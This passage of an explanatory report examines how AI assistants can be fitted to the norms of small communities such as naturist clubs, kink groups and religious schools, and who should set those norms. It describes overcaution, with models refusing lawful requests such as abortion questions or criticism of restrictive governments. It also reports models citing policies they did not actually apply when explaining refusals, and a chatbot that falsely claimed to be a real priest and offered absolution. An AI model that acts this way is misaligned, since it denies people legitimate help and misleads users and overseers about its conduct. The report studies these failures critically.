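| Llama 3.1 70B | 34% | 30% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 10% | 29% |

Random guessing would find the favourite about 25% of the time, so even the best model was not far above chance. Scores for identifying communities were high, but GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy when the researchers hid the votes, which suggests that it mostly recognised the topic. A model can identify a post as coming from a naturist forum without being able to predict what naturists would think of it.

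DeepSeek-R1 did worst on the first three tasks in this table, but the judges, three other AI models, rated its written replies highest. Its low scores may partly reflect Lin and Wei's limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer, which could cut off a model that reasons at length. The judges assessed tone and style, not whether the advice was right, so an assistant could do well on the reply-writing task by sounding like a club regular while giving visitors wrong advice, such as an incorrect rule about towels.

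Models were less accurate for communities with fewer subscribers, which is the most worrying result for the lake club. They did better with a written profile than with only basic information about the subreddit, and better still with the raw conversations. A small group can therefore offset some of this disadvantage by supplying more of its own writing.

The benchmark measures preference by votes, which presumably also depend on which comments people saw. Newer models have since overtaken those in the table and may do better. Lin and Wei give no separate scores for sexual or stigmatised communities.

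### Profiles of individual members

Members of a community differ, so an alternative is to fit the model to each person. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) started from a 57-question survey that measures how much a person prioritises each of 19 values, such as tolerance or achievement. They drew 152 varied profiles from a representative sample of 959 Americans.

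When someone asks for advice, a classifier gives each value a relevance of 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies the relevance by the person's priority for that value, measured against their own average, and puts the two highest-scoring values in the prompt. For example, tolerance with a priority of 0.8 and a relevance of 1 scores 0.8, so it outranks security with a priority of 1.2 and a relevance of 0.5, which scores 0.6. The system also includes in the prompt relevant values that the person cares little about.

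| What the model had to work with | Match with the person's priorities |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| Only the most relevant values | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus extra training for each value | 0.52 |

The match is a rank correlation, where 1 means the answer reflects the person's values in exactly the right order. Demographic labels made almost no difference, which suggests that telling an assistant "I am a naturist" may achieve little. The selected values worked better than the full list, so the secretary may also get better results from the six rules that matter for a task than from the whole handbook.

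An AI model scored these matches, and human raters saw a smaller effect. On a six-point scale, they rated the presence of the chosen values at 4.62 with the targeted prompt and 4.44 without it. Answers were hardest to steer towards values such as power and status. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, helpful defaults. Answers might be hard to steer towards the values of kink communities for the same reason, although the study did not test any.

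A value profile is sensitive personal data, and one that recorded someone's sexual norms would be even more sensitive. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want users to be able to withdraw their consent, and warn that advice matched to people's values can also be used to persuade them.

### Models trained to follow a stated policy

A model may ignore a community's rules because it was trained to follow one fixed standard. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow a standard that varies by deployer. The deployer writes a policy in ordinary language stating what the model may and may not produce. The developer reviews the policy, edits it if necessary and adds it to the system prompt. End users cannot change it.

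To build the training data, the researchers sorted about 40,000 requests by the kinds of risk they involved, such as violence or invasion of privacy. They paired each request with several policies, some that allowed those risks and some that did not. They then collected different answers and penalized them slightly for including a risk the policy allowed, more for failing to address the request, and most for including a forbidden risk. The model therefore learned to prefer a harmless answer if it could address the request, a risky but allowed answer to a refusal, and a refusal to a forbidden answer. The final dataset had 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

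Zhang and colleagues left weapons, drugs and sexual content out of the training policies to see whether the model could follow policies on subjects it had not practised. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B on the unfamiliar policies:

| Version | Helpful and within the policy | Helpful but against the policy | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt | 14.7% | 2.9% | 0.09 |
| Policy and five examples in the prompt | 20.2% | 3.0% | 0.14 |
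| Trained to follow policies | 42.8% | 8.0% | 0.29 |

In the overall score, a helpful answer earns up to one point if it follows the policy and loses up to one if it breaks it, while a refusal counts as zero. Compared with using the policy alone, training nearly tripled both the share of useful, permitted answers and the share that broke the policy, which rose to about one in twelve. A kink educator might accept more violations in return for fewer refusals, but a religious school probably would not.

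The researchers also wrote policies for five invented organisations and had people judge the answers to 200 requests. The trained model gave a helpful, permitted answer to 77% and broke the policy in 8%. It struggled most with requests that were only partly allowed. One organisation, a book publisher in the Arab and Islamic regions, had a policy that ruled out alcohol. When asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model had the character serve juice, coffee and tea. Another version of Llama, with the same policy and five examples in its prompt, wrote about beer and wine.

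This method would suit a small group well because the group supplies a page of text and the developer does the training. But a group cannot use it until a developer offers it. The evidence on sexual content is also thin, since that was one of three unfamiliar categories and has no separate score.

### Classifiers that read the community's policy

A group that runs its own forum or assistant can add a filter that applies its rules. An ordinary filter is trained on thousands of labelled examples, without the policy used to label them. With gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the group supplies its written policy along with the text to check, and the model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a decision. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends it for nuanced subjects and for deployers with too few examples to train a filter,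 which includes most small communities.

Anyone can download, change and use gpt-oss-safeguard for free. The smaller of its two versions fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed, so a club could run it on one good desktop computer. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests a policy of 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly a page, in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and borderline examples. It advises against words such as "generally" and recommends sending unclear cases to a person.

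For the lake club's forum, the policy might define consent as express permission from everyone recognisable in a picture. It could forbid offers to share beach snapshots without that permission and allow frank discussion of nudity and erections. One example might be a member asking whether a photograph taken from behind needs permission. A mosque's forum could use the same software but forbid frank discussion of nudity.

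OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b and 20b models were fully correct on 46.3% and 43.6% of items in an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 Thinking. To be fully correct on an item, a model had to be right about every one of several policies. A model that was right 85% of the time on each of five independent policies would be right on all five only 44% of the time. A club with one short policy should therefore see a lower error rate. But the test used OpenAI's own policies, so it does not show how well the models understand a norm that most people find strange.

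OpenAI acknowledges that a filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its model, and that the model is slow and needs a lot of computing power. Speed matters less to a forum with fifty posts a day. The model's explanations can also include invented content, such as language that does not reflect the policy it was given, so moderators can't rely on them to explain its decisions. *GSPR* (2025) describes another classifier that takes the policy as input and uses fewer tokens to reason about it.

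The larger limitation is that a filter can only block or label text. It can make an assistant stricter or replace a poor filter that the club controls, but it can't remove the developer's own filters or get a model that refuses to write the visitor guide to write it.

### Small community models that advise a large one

A group might want the writing ability of a large commercial model without relying on what it learned about the group in training. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) combines a large model with several small ones, each trained on one community's writing. When a user asks for a particular group's view, every small model writes a comment. The large model then selects the comment that best fits the group and bases its answer on it.

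The small models were copies of Mistral 7B, a downloadable model. The researchers adapted them with LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. Training an adapter takes much less memory than retraining the whole model.

On American survey questions, ChatGPT chose a given group's most common answer 56.4% of the time with help from small models trained on particular communities, and 53.1% without it. A developer can cover another community later by adding a small model for it. Adding one trained on Asian or African cultural norms brought the answers 5% to 7% closer to survey results from those regions, without making them worse for others.

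On average, the large model's final answer reflected only about half of the small models' comments, and about a third of its sentences contained material that none of the small models had supplied. For example, the large model might leave out a naturist model's correct comment that the pool requires nudity, or add a paragraph about swimsuits.

*VITAL* (2025) tested the method on health questions and got poor results. With Llama 2 7B, the method scored 15.15, against 20.62 for the model on its own and 23.69 for the model with a simple prompt. Using a main model that specialised in health reduced the score further, to 12.00. A sexual-health charity should therefore try a good prompt first.

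The six original communities were left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news outlets and social media groups. All of them produce enormous amounts of text, and none is small or centred on sexuality. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough writing from a community may be difficult. Their method also has to run all the small models for every request, which takes more computation than using a prompt.

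### Fine-tuning a downloadable model

A group can also train a downloadable model on its own writing and use it directly. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a group can often adapt one on a single graphics card using LoRA. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) proposes a network that generates an adapter for any chosen set of written safety policies, so groups could eventually avoid doing their own training.

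Downloadable models have advantages regardless of their accuracy. The group decides when to change versions, so the assistant will not suddenly refuse a subject it handled the week before, as GPT-5 did with abortion. Members' questions can stay on the group's computer, which matters to anyone who could lose a job if their questions became known. The group also does not need approval from a payment company or app store.

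In return, the group takes on work that a developer would otherwise do, including protecting children and people who have not consented. It also gets a smaller, less capable model and may have only a narrow range of training material. A model trained on forty etiquette pages may repeat them without learning how to answer a nervous visitor. Lin and Wei fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data from many subreddits, and it predicted individuals' survey answers better than a model that received only their demographic details. The result is encouraging for a federation of many clubs, but it does not show what one club could achieve.

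### Learning from what a community accepts

Preference training normally needs people to compare answers. Hiring outsiders to judge posts about kink or eating disorders risks misrepresenting the community, and asking members to do it may distress them. Gerard and Volkova (2026) try to avoid both problems in *Density-Guided Response Optimization* by learning from posts that a community has already accepted.

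One method starts with an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers. These numbers are coordinates in a "representation space", where texts with similar meanings are close together. Replies that members upvote, answer or leave in place tend to form clusters in this space. A new reply inside a cluster resembles what the community usually accepts, so the method uses closeness to a cluster as a sign of the community's preference.

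What counts as a good reply depends on the question. The method therefore finds the 150 earlier posts most similar to the new one and considers only the accepted replies to those. It scores a possible reply x by its distance from each accepted reply:

score(x) = average of e^(−distance² ÷ 2σ²)

The setting σ controls how quickly an accepted reply's influence fades with distance. Suppose σ is 1 and there are only three accepted replies. A candidate at distances of 0.5, 0.5 and 1 from them scores 0.79, while one at 2, 2 and 2.5 scores 0.10, so the method marks the first as preferred. Training on many such pairs makes the model more likely to write replies like the first and less likely to write ones like the second.

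Gerard and Volkova first tested the method in seven subreddits where votes showed which of two replies members preferred. The method scored the preferred reply higher 57% to 72% of the time, while a reward model trained on human preferences was right 65% to 80% of the time. The method did worse in every case when it compared replies with a random sample from the whole subreddit instead of with replies to similar posts. It was most reliable when members agreed strongly.

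They then trained a small model, Pythia 2.8B, for communities without such comparisons. AI judges chose between its replies and those of the same model adapted in simpler ways.

| Community | Posts available | Preferred to examples in the prompt | Preferred to ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating-disorder support, Reddit | 9.2 million | 65.8% | 53.8% |
| Eating-disorder support, forums | 1.6 million | 64.1% | 57.6% |
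| Eating-disorder support, Twitter | 43,000 | 66.3% | 56.9% |
| Conflict documentation, VKontakte | 8.3 million | 59.9% | 55.3% |

The method is only modestly better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same posts, so a group with limited skills could reasonably choose fine-tuning, which is simpler. (For the Reddit groups, the article's text gives 58.8% but its table gives 53.8%.) The judges agreed with the majority of three human experts in about 78% of sampled cases. They assessed whether replies were relevant and sounded authentic, not whether they were safe or true.

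This is the only test here on a clearly stigmatised group. However, people with eating disorders are not a sexual community, and even the smallest dataset had 43,000 posts. In the Reddit check, the scoring came within 5% of its best accuracy with 50 to 1,450 training pairs, which seems manageable for a club. Gerard and Volkova still consider the method unsuitable for small communities, which need people to supervise the training explicitly.

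The scores mean little when every candidate reply is far from the accepted ones. In one discussion about buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide, both candidates were poor, and the method ranked an irrelevant definition of the keto diet higher. The method also copies harmful norms along with good ones. An eating-disorder forum may have accepted dangerous dieting advice, and a coordinated group can vote for whatever it wants the model to learn. Acceptance depends on the moderators, the platform and the most active members, so Gerard and Volkova regard their method as an analysis tool that is not ready for deployment without further oversight.

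Platform censorship is a serious problem for naturist and kink communities, because a model fitted to accepted posts will reflect any earlier removal of lawful ones. Suppose members wrote 50 frank replies and 50 euphemistic ones, and a filter removed 80% of the frank ones. Only 10 frank replies would remain alongside the 50 euphemistic ones, so frankness would look like a minority taste. Members who learned to word their replies to avoid the filter would strengthen that impression.

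FetLife's archive would have a similar gap, because the site deleted hundreds of groups under pressure from a card company. A model trained on what remained could learn the card company's limits as if kink communities had chosen them. Newsletters, club rules and workshop notes that were never posted on a platform would be a better source, though there are fewer of them.

### Assistants that communities have built

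Most assistants built for a particular community use simpler methods. Magisterium AI, which the company Longbeard launched in 2023, searches Catholic Church documents for relevant passages, adds them to the prompt, and cites them in its answers. Ansari, an open-source assistant for Muslims, works similarly with the Quran and collections of hadith. Someone who asks Magisterium AI about sex before marriage should get the Church's teaching, which is stricter than a general assistant's usual answer.

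Sexual-health and LGBTQ organisations have been more cautious about what they let a model write. Planned Parenthood's chatbot Roo, introduced in 2019, matched teenagers' questions about sex and relationships to answers the organisation had approved. This prevents improvised advice but limits the bot to questions somebody anticipated. The Trevor Project, which runs a crisis line for LGBTQ young people, fine-tuned the downloadable model GPT-2 on transcripts of practice conversations to simulate a teenager called Riley. Trainee counsellors could practise with Riley, which was announced in 2021, but it did not talk to young people in crisis.

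An assistant built by a community can still violate that community's norms. In April 2024 the American group Catholic Answers released a chatbot in the form of a priest, Father Justin. It told users that it was a real priest and offered one of them absolution, which in Catholic teaching only an ordained priest can give. Within days, Catholic Answers made the character a layman.

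## How to divide authority over norms

Catholic Answers could demote Father Justin within days because it ran the chatbot itself. The lake club's secretary, typing into ChatGPT, can reword her request and do little else. How far a community's norms count depends on who writes the rules, who applies them and who can correct a mistake. There are at least five ways to arrange this:

- the developer sets one standard for everybody;
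- deployers choose their own rules above a floor;
- communities ratify rules that deployers then apply;
- human rights standards bind developers, deployers and communities alike;
- communities run their own models.

The chain of command that OpenAI and Anthropic use today combines the first two. Under any of the five, somebody has to decide how much weight to give people's wishes about what strangers do in private.

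### One novel and two readers

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen published a short proof, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. In its example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel, and either one of them reads it or nobody does.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
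| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

The prude would dislike reading the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would enjoy the book, but he would prefer that the prude read it.

Sen applied two principles that most people accept. Under the first, minimal liberty, a person decides between two outcomes that differ only in whether that person reads the book. Under the second, unanimity, society should rank one outcome above another if everybody prefers it.

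1. Compare the prude reading the book with nobody reading it. Only the prude's reading is at stake, so he decides, and "nobody" ranks above "the prude".
2. Compare the lewd reader reading it with nobody reading it. The lewd reader decides, and "the lewd reader" ranks above "nobody".
3. Compare the two men. Both prefer that the prude read it, so "the prude" ranks above "the lewd reader".

The ranking is circular. The prude reading the book ranks above the lewd reader reading it, which ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above the prude reading it. Whatever society chooses, another option ranks higher. Sen proved that no method of collective choice can rule this out if it must accept every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide one private matter.

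The first two steps don't conflict. They give the book to the lewd reader and leave the prude alone, as most liberals would recommend. The ranking becomes circular only because each man cares about what the other reads.

### Should raters' wishes about other people count?

A rater who prefers a polite refusal over a naturist visitor guide may be in much the same position as Sen's prude. He will never use the guide, but his choice affects what a stranger can read. Preference training protects the stranger even less than Sen's unanimity principle does, because it can override her preference without everyone agreeing.

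The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Sen in 1974 that rights do not rank outcomes. People exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and collective choice covers whatever is left. A developer who agreed with Nozick would leave private matters out of the ratings, but someone would still have to decide which matters are private. A club's towel rules surely are, while an image generator that could also make nude images of a real person is not.

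Allan Gibbard suggested in the same year that people should be able to trade their rights away. The prude could promise to read the novel if the lewd reader promised not to, and both would prefer that to the lewd reader reading it. Sen doubted that anyone could enforce such a contract without watching people read. Raters and the secretary never meet, so they cannot bargain anyway.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have counted people's personal preferences, which are about their own lives, but not their external preferences, which are about what other people should have or do. He argued that if a society counts external preferences, people who are widely despised get less because others despise them. Sen thought that people might set aside some of their external preferences themselves, since the prude can dislike the other man's reading and still not want his dislike to decide the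 matter.

Dworkin's distinction seems the most useful for training an assistant. Suppose 100 raters compare a refusal with the naturist guide, and 76 choose the refusal. Of those 76, 60 say only that people shouldn't socialise naked, while 16 mention safety or the quality of the answer. If the developer sets aside the 60 votes, the guide wins 24 to 16. To be consistent, the developer would also have to set aside the vote of anyone who chose the guide only because other people ought to be free to undress. This is a real drawback, because small groups often depend on the goodwill of outsiders.

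A wish about other people's conduct is also different from evidence that the conduct harms someone. After OpenAI announced its adult mode in October 2025, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, said that nobody, including adults, should do erotic roleplay with chatbots, according to 404 Media. Amanda Askell of Anthropic was more worried about AI romance than about erotica, because romance could make users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. Researchers can test Askell's claim, and if it is true, it matters however few people believe it. The campaign group may also have evidence of harm, which a developer should weigh. But a mere wish that other adults abstain, like the prude's, does not become evidence of harm when more people share it.

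Separating wishes from evidence requires knowing raters' reasons, which ordinary comparisons don't record. Raters who knew the rule could also present their disapproval as a safety concern.

### One standard, with advice from the public

A single standard set by the developer is easy to publish, criticise and test. A small group can benefit from it without finding a sympathetic deployer, and a hostile local majority cannot tighten it for one region. The developer also sees misuse across all its products, including misuse that a club would miss because it sees only its own members.

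The obvious objection is that nobody chose the developer, and its interests differ from its users'. OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of its three goals. OpenAI's decisions to announce and then withdraw an erotica feature also followed its business priorities, and the interests of kink writers hardly figured in them. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) notes that Altman announced the feature amid reports that people were spending less time on ChatGPT, and that OpenAI withdrew it as it turned towards business customers.

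American lawmakers could not easily take over setting these norms. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) points out that regulating the contents of documents that set a model's values runs into the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Developers have instead tried to make their rules more legitimate by asking the public for input.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to involve the public in writing a model's principles. It builds on Constitutional AI, which trains a model to judge answers against written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this more transparent than training on the opaque choices of paid raters, because anyone can read the principles and argue about them. For the 2024 project, members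 of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them. The researchers used the votes to select guidelines, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and then trained and tested a model on the result.

The public's model performed at least as well as Anthropic's own version. But *Alignment as Jurisprudence* also calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", since the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. Including a principle in the constitution also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows a particular principle. It also cites research in which general principles made a model fairly harmless, while specific ones gave finer control. "Do not treat non-sexual nudity as sexual" would therefore probably help naturists more than "respect all communities".

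OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each to try other methods. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that every session one team ran included a small group who strongly believed it was wrong to restrict what assistants may answer, and that majority voting overruled them each time. The same team looked for rules that opposing camps could all accept, and every guideline it produced with American participants had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. This method protects a minority only if the organisers treat it as one of the camps. Naturists presumably vote for all parties, so a rule could win that level of support from each political group even if every naturist opposed it.

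Another team let people spread voting tokens over many statements to show how strongly they felt about each. Participants thought methods were more democratic and fair if they showed strength of feeling while giving everyone an equal say. A small community could put all its tokens on the one rule that affects it.

### What the public said about sexual content

In OpenAI's largest consultation of this kind, *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 invented requests. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

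People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce these disagreements, and its staff then decided which to adopt. OpenAI warned that changes to higher-ranking rules were less likely to succeed, so the ban on erotica was among the hardest rules to change.

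OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary, reports that a large share of participants supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but it gives no percentage. OpenAI replied that this matched its earlier intentions, but deferred the change, saying it needed more research and product work. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same account and notes that the company keeps the final decision. OpenAI announced its adult mode two months later, then shelved it.

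On this question, the sampled public was more permissive than OpenAI, which weakens any claim that OpenAI restricts erotica because most people want it to. OpenAI does have good reason to be cautious about the result, because participants ranked answers without being asked to weigh principles against each other, such as freedom to read erotica against children's safety or the risk of emotional dependence. Participants also had to read English, and teams in the earlier grant programme had found that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. Although the survey is decent evidence that many adults don't object to erotica, it is of little use for deciding how to offer it safely.

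### Can a representative sample speak for a small minority?

If a kink community makes up 0.5% of the population, a representative sample of 1,000 people would include about five members. In OpenAI's data, an average of about 17 participants assessed each request, so the chance that at least one belonged to the community is 1 − 0.995¹⁷, or about 8%. A bigger sample would measure the public's opinion of the community more precisely, but that opinion is no substitute for the community's own.

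The way a developer condenses the answers matters as well. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published the criteria that the same participants had used, about 15,000 of them for 986 requests. Participants rated a criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, even those that conflict, and scores an answer by adding up the contributions of the criteria it meets:

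contribution = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion that one participant wrote and rated 10 contributes 10 to the score, the same as one that sixteen participants rated 5 on average, because the 5 is multiplied by the fourth root of 16, which is 2. A single naturist who happened to see a relevant request could therefore noticeably affect the score.

The condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the "dominant perspectives" among participants. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, somebody had written that the answer should cover only those advantages, without moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The condensed version kept a neutral tone but dropped that limit, and added that the answer should mention gender equality.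 There is a case for mentioning it, since polygyny affects women who may have had little choice. But if developers condensed views on a naturist guide in the same way, the secretary could again get the unrequested paragraph she was trying to avoid.

A developer that wants to know a small group's norms should ask the group separately, and ask enough members to show where they disagree. OpenAI has suggested that future work could produce several defaults instead of one, each reflecting a different perspective. A developer could then consult naturists about the naturist default without giving them a veto over anyone else's.

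### Deployers above a floor

Letting deployers choose the norms allows a sex-education charity and a strict school to use the same model in opposite ways. A deployer usually knows its users better than the developer does, and a bad choice affects only one product's users instead of a billion people. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec still lets deployers choose, according to Newsroom America.

But a deployer is often a business with no connection to the community. The campsite firm that wants family-friendly answers did not consult the lake club, and the secretary cannot see the firm's instruction. Payment companies and app stores can also push deployers towards stricter rules than the developer requires. Deployers' freedom also depends on the developer's minimum rules, such as Anthropic's ban on erotic chats.

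Some of these problems can be fixed. A club can become its own deployer by writing a page of instructions, and deployers could publish the rules they give the model. Developers could also give a reason for every rule in the floor, such as protecting children or people in photographs. A rule whose only reason is that most people find a practice distasteful should be a default that deployers can change.

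### Rules that a community ratifies

Under this arrangement the club's committee would draft a page of rules, the members would vote on it, and the deployer would put it in the prompt. The committee would later review disputed answers and amend the rules. The people who live by the norm would then write it, as they already do on the beach. Regular revision also had public support in one project in OpenAI's grant programme, where 85% of participants on average backed a clause calling for the policy to be "expanded on and updated regularly".

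The main difficulty is determining who speaks for a community. AANR's members are a tiny share of the people it says it serves, and groups such as SCNA have their own norms. Kink communities are mostly loose networks, and transgender people have no organization that could ratify anything on their behalf. Even in a club, a vote repeats majority rule on a smaller scale, so 60 members can bind the other 40.

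Ratification can still work where people join voluntarily, can leave, and can find another group with different rules. It suits clubs and congregations much better than identities people don't choose. Its scope should also be narrow. The lake club's members can decide what its guide tells visitors about towels, but not what an assistant tells naturists elsewhere, and they can't vote away an individual's right to refuse to be photographed.

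### Human rights standards for everyone

Human rights are meant to protect a community even when it loses every vote. They can also protect people from their own communities. In *Exploring LGBTQ+ Bias in Generative AI Answers*, Vicsek, Vancsó and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots statements such as "being gay is wrong", sometimes adding that the speaker lived in Russia or Saudi Arabia, or was an Orthodox Christian or a conservative Muslim. They collected 800 replies in February 2024.

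ChatGPT 3.5 and Google's Bard both changed their support for LGBTQ+ people according to the speaker's background. ChatGPT tended towards cultural relativism, stressing that views differ and deserve respect, while Bard more often appealed to human rights. Both systems are long obsolete, so the results show little about current assistants. But they do show that an assistant fitted to a culture may give a gay Saudi user the norms of the majority around him. Vicsek and colleagues argue that developers should respect cultural beliefs only as far as those beliefs don't lead to human rights violations.

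In July 2026 the Oversight Board extended its human rights approach from Meta's platforms to the whole industry. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested 10 commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world, and for opinions on whether people should support or protest against those governments and leaders. It sent the requests from an internet address in Australia to models that ran mainly on computers in the United States.

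The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about places with permissive speech laws and 34% about places with restrictive ones. When asked for opinions, they refused at similar rates for both, but they were more likely to discourage protest against the restrictive governments, often citing safety and legal risks. In effect, the models applied one country's speech restrictions to a user in another country, where the speech was lawful.

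The Board also found the models' explanations unreliable. When asked for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping or Mohammed bin Salman, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but they wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board chose to use few prompts and could not tell whether training data, alignment or deliberate restrictions caused the difference.

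The refusal rates don't apply to sexuality, because the Board asked nothing about sex or nudity. The finding about explanations probably does, since nothing suggests that models explain their refusals more accurately on one subject than another. If ChatGPT tells the secretary that a policy forbids her illustration, that doesn't prove the policy exists. A researcher could easily use the same method to study nudity. They could ask for a guide to a naturist beach in France and another for a beach in a country that punishes public nudity, then check whether the second country's law affects what a user in Australia gets.

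The legal argument applies less well to nudity and sexuality. Human rights law protects political criticism especially strongly, and a flyer about a king rarely endangers a child or exposes someone's body without consent. The treaty behind the Board's test also lets states restrict expression to protect public morals, which a government hostile to naturists or gay people could cite. The United Nations Human Rights Committee partly addressed this worry in General Comment No. 34 (2011), which says that such limits must not rest on a single moral tradition.

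Human rights are also too general to provide the detailed rules in a visitor guide. No treaty covers the use of towels, for example, and the Board's own members split three ways in 2023 over what equality requires of a nudity rule. These are reasons not to derive rules from human rights, but they are much weaker reasons not to test rules against them. A developer could ask whether each rule in its floor serves a legitimate aim and restricts people no more than necessary, and an outside panel could hear appeals. In the United States, such a panel would probably have to be voluntary because of the First Amendment problem.

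### Models that communities run themselves

A group with its own downloadable model needs nobody's approval. Such a model also protects members who could lose a job or go to prison over their questions better than any developer's promise of privacy.

The danger of communities running their own models is that they can also drop the minimum rules meant for everyone. The software that lets a kink group discuss consensual bondage frankly will also serve a group that ignores consent, and no developer can withdraw a model that people have already copied. Preventing careful communities from running models would do little to reduce this danger, because careless ones can already get them. Under the forum post *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, one commenter argued that society cannot stop everyone from running a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek at home, and reported that it continued explicit scenes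 in about 13 of 15 attempts. Criminal law still applies to whoever uses the model, but it is harder to enforce when the only record is on a private computer.

A more serious worry is that developers could use this option as an excuse not to accommodate minority norms in their general-purpose assistants. Telling naturists to run their own model is a little like telling a Himba woman to start her own social network instead of using Instagram. She might keep her photograph up, but she would lose the audience and tools other users have.

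### Four deployments compared

The five answers give different results for a naturist club's visitor guide, a charity's sex-education service, a kink community's consent adviser, and a tutor at a strict religious school.

| Who has the main say | Naturist guide | Sex education | Consent adviser | Religious tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Guide allowed, but perhaps with hotel manners | Same frankness in every service | Safety advice likely, some scenes in doubt | Same answers as other pupils get |
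| Deployer above a floor | Works well if the club is the deployer | Charity adjusts answers to age | Depends on how the floor treats fetishes | School can be as strict as it likes |
| Community ratifies | Members settle the details | No clear community to ask | Members define good practice | Adults ratify rules for children |
| Human rights | Protect the guide but cannot write it | Support access to health information | Protect adults' privacy and expression | Protect both the school's beliefs and the pupils |
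| Community's own model | Possible, but hardly worth the effort | Risk of medical errors | Best privacy, fewest safeguards | Easy to restrict, hard for outsiders to inspect |

Ratified rules in the club's prompt are clearly the best fit for the naturist guide, because the guide covers the club's own beach and the likely mistakes, such as wrong advice about swimsuits, are easy to correct. The developer has to let the model write the guide but should otherwise not intervene.

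Sex education is different because its users don't form a community, and many are under 18. A vote among them would be a strange way to decide what an assistant says about contraception. Medical evidence and professional standards should settle the facts, and the charity should choose the tone and the level of detail for each age. The wishes of strangers who would rather teenagers didn't know these facts are similar to the prude's. Parents have a better claim to be heard, but only about their own children.

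Authority over the consent adviser is the hardest to divide. Suppose the adviser helps members of a kink group agree on limits and stop signals before they meet. The group knows far more about this than a developer does, but a mistake could injure someone, for example if the adviser treats consent to one act as consent to another. The group should write the guidance, subject to a minimum requirement of present, specific consent from every adult involved. Most kink groups would write that rule themselves. Individual members need a say as well. *OpenAI’s NSFW policy* suggests letting each user choose a level of explicitness and set limits the model must never cross. A member's own limit should prevail over the group's looser norm.

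An adviser also has to avoid deciding what members "really" want. OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model that does this risks "paternalism or worse". The model may point out an overlooked consequence and help someone reflect, but it should leave the decision to them.

The religious tutor shows that pooled public opinion can override conservative communities too. In one *CoVal* request, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs were. One of the four condensed criteria was that the assistant affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. Both versions of GPT-5 that Hitzig and colleagues compared met this criterion, although one also offered wording for a family whose faith reserves sex for marriage between a man and a woman. A school should be able to have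 its tutor present such a teaching as the school's own, without an unrequested rebuttal. But the school should not be able to have the tutor misstate medical facts or tell a gay pupil that he is worthless. The pupils did not choose the school's rules, so its authority over them needs firmer limits than a club's authority over adults.

A reasonable division for the four would look like this:

| | Naturist guide | Sex education | Consent adviser | Religious tutor |
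|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer decides | Protection of children and people in pictures | Bans on sexualising minors; minimum accuracy | Bans on abuse and non-consensual content | Minimum protections for pupils |
| Deployer decides | How to apply the club's rules | Tone, detail and age bands | Privacy, records and human backup | Subjects and teaching materials |
| Community decides | Etiquette and photography | Advises on language and examples | Good practice; each member sets personal limits | Religious teaching |
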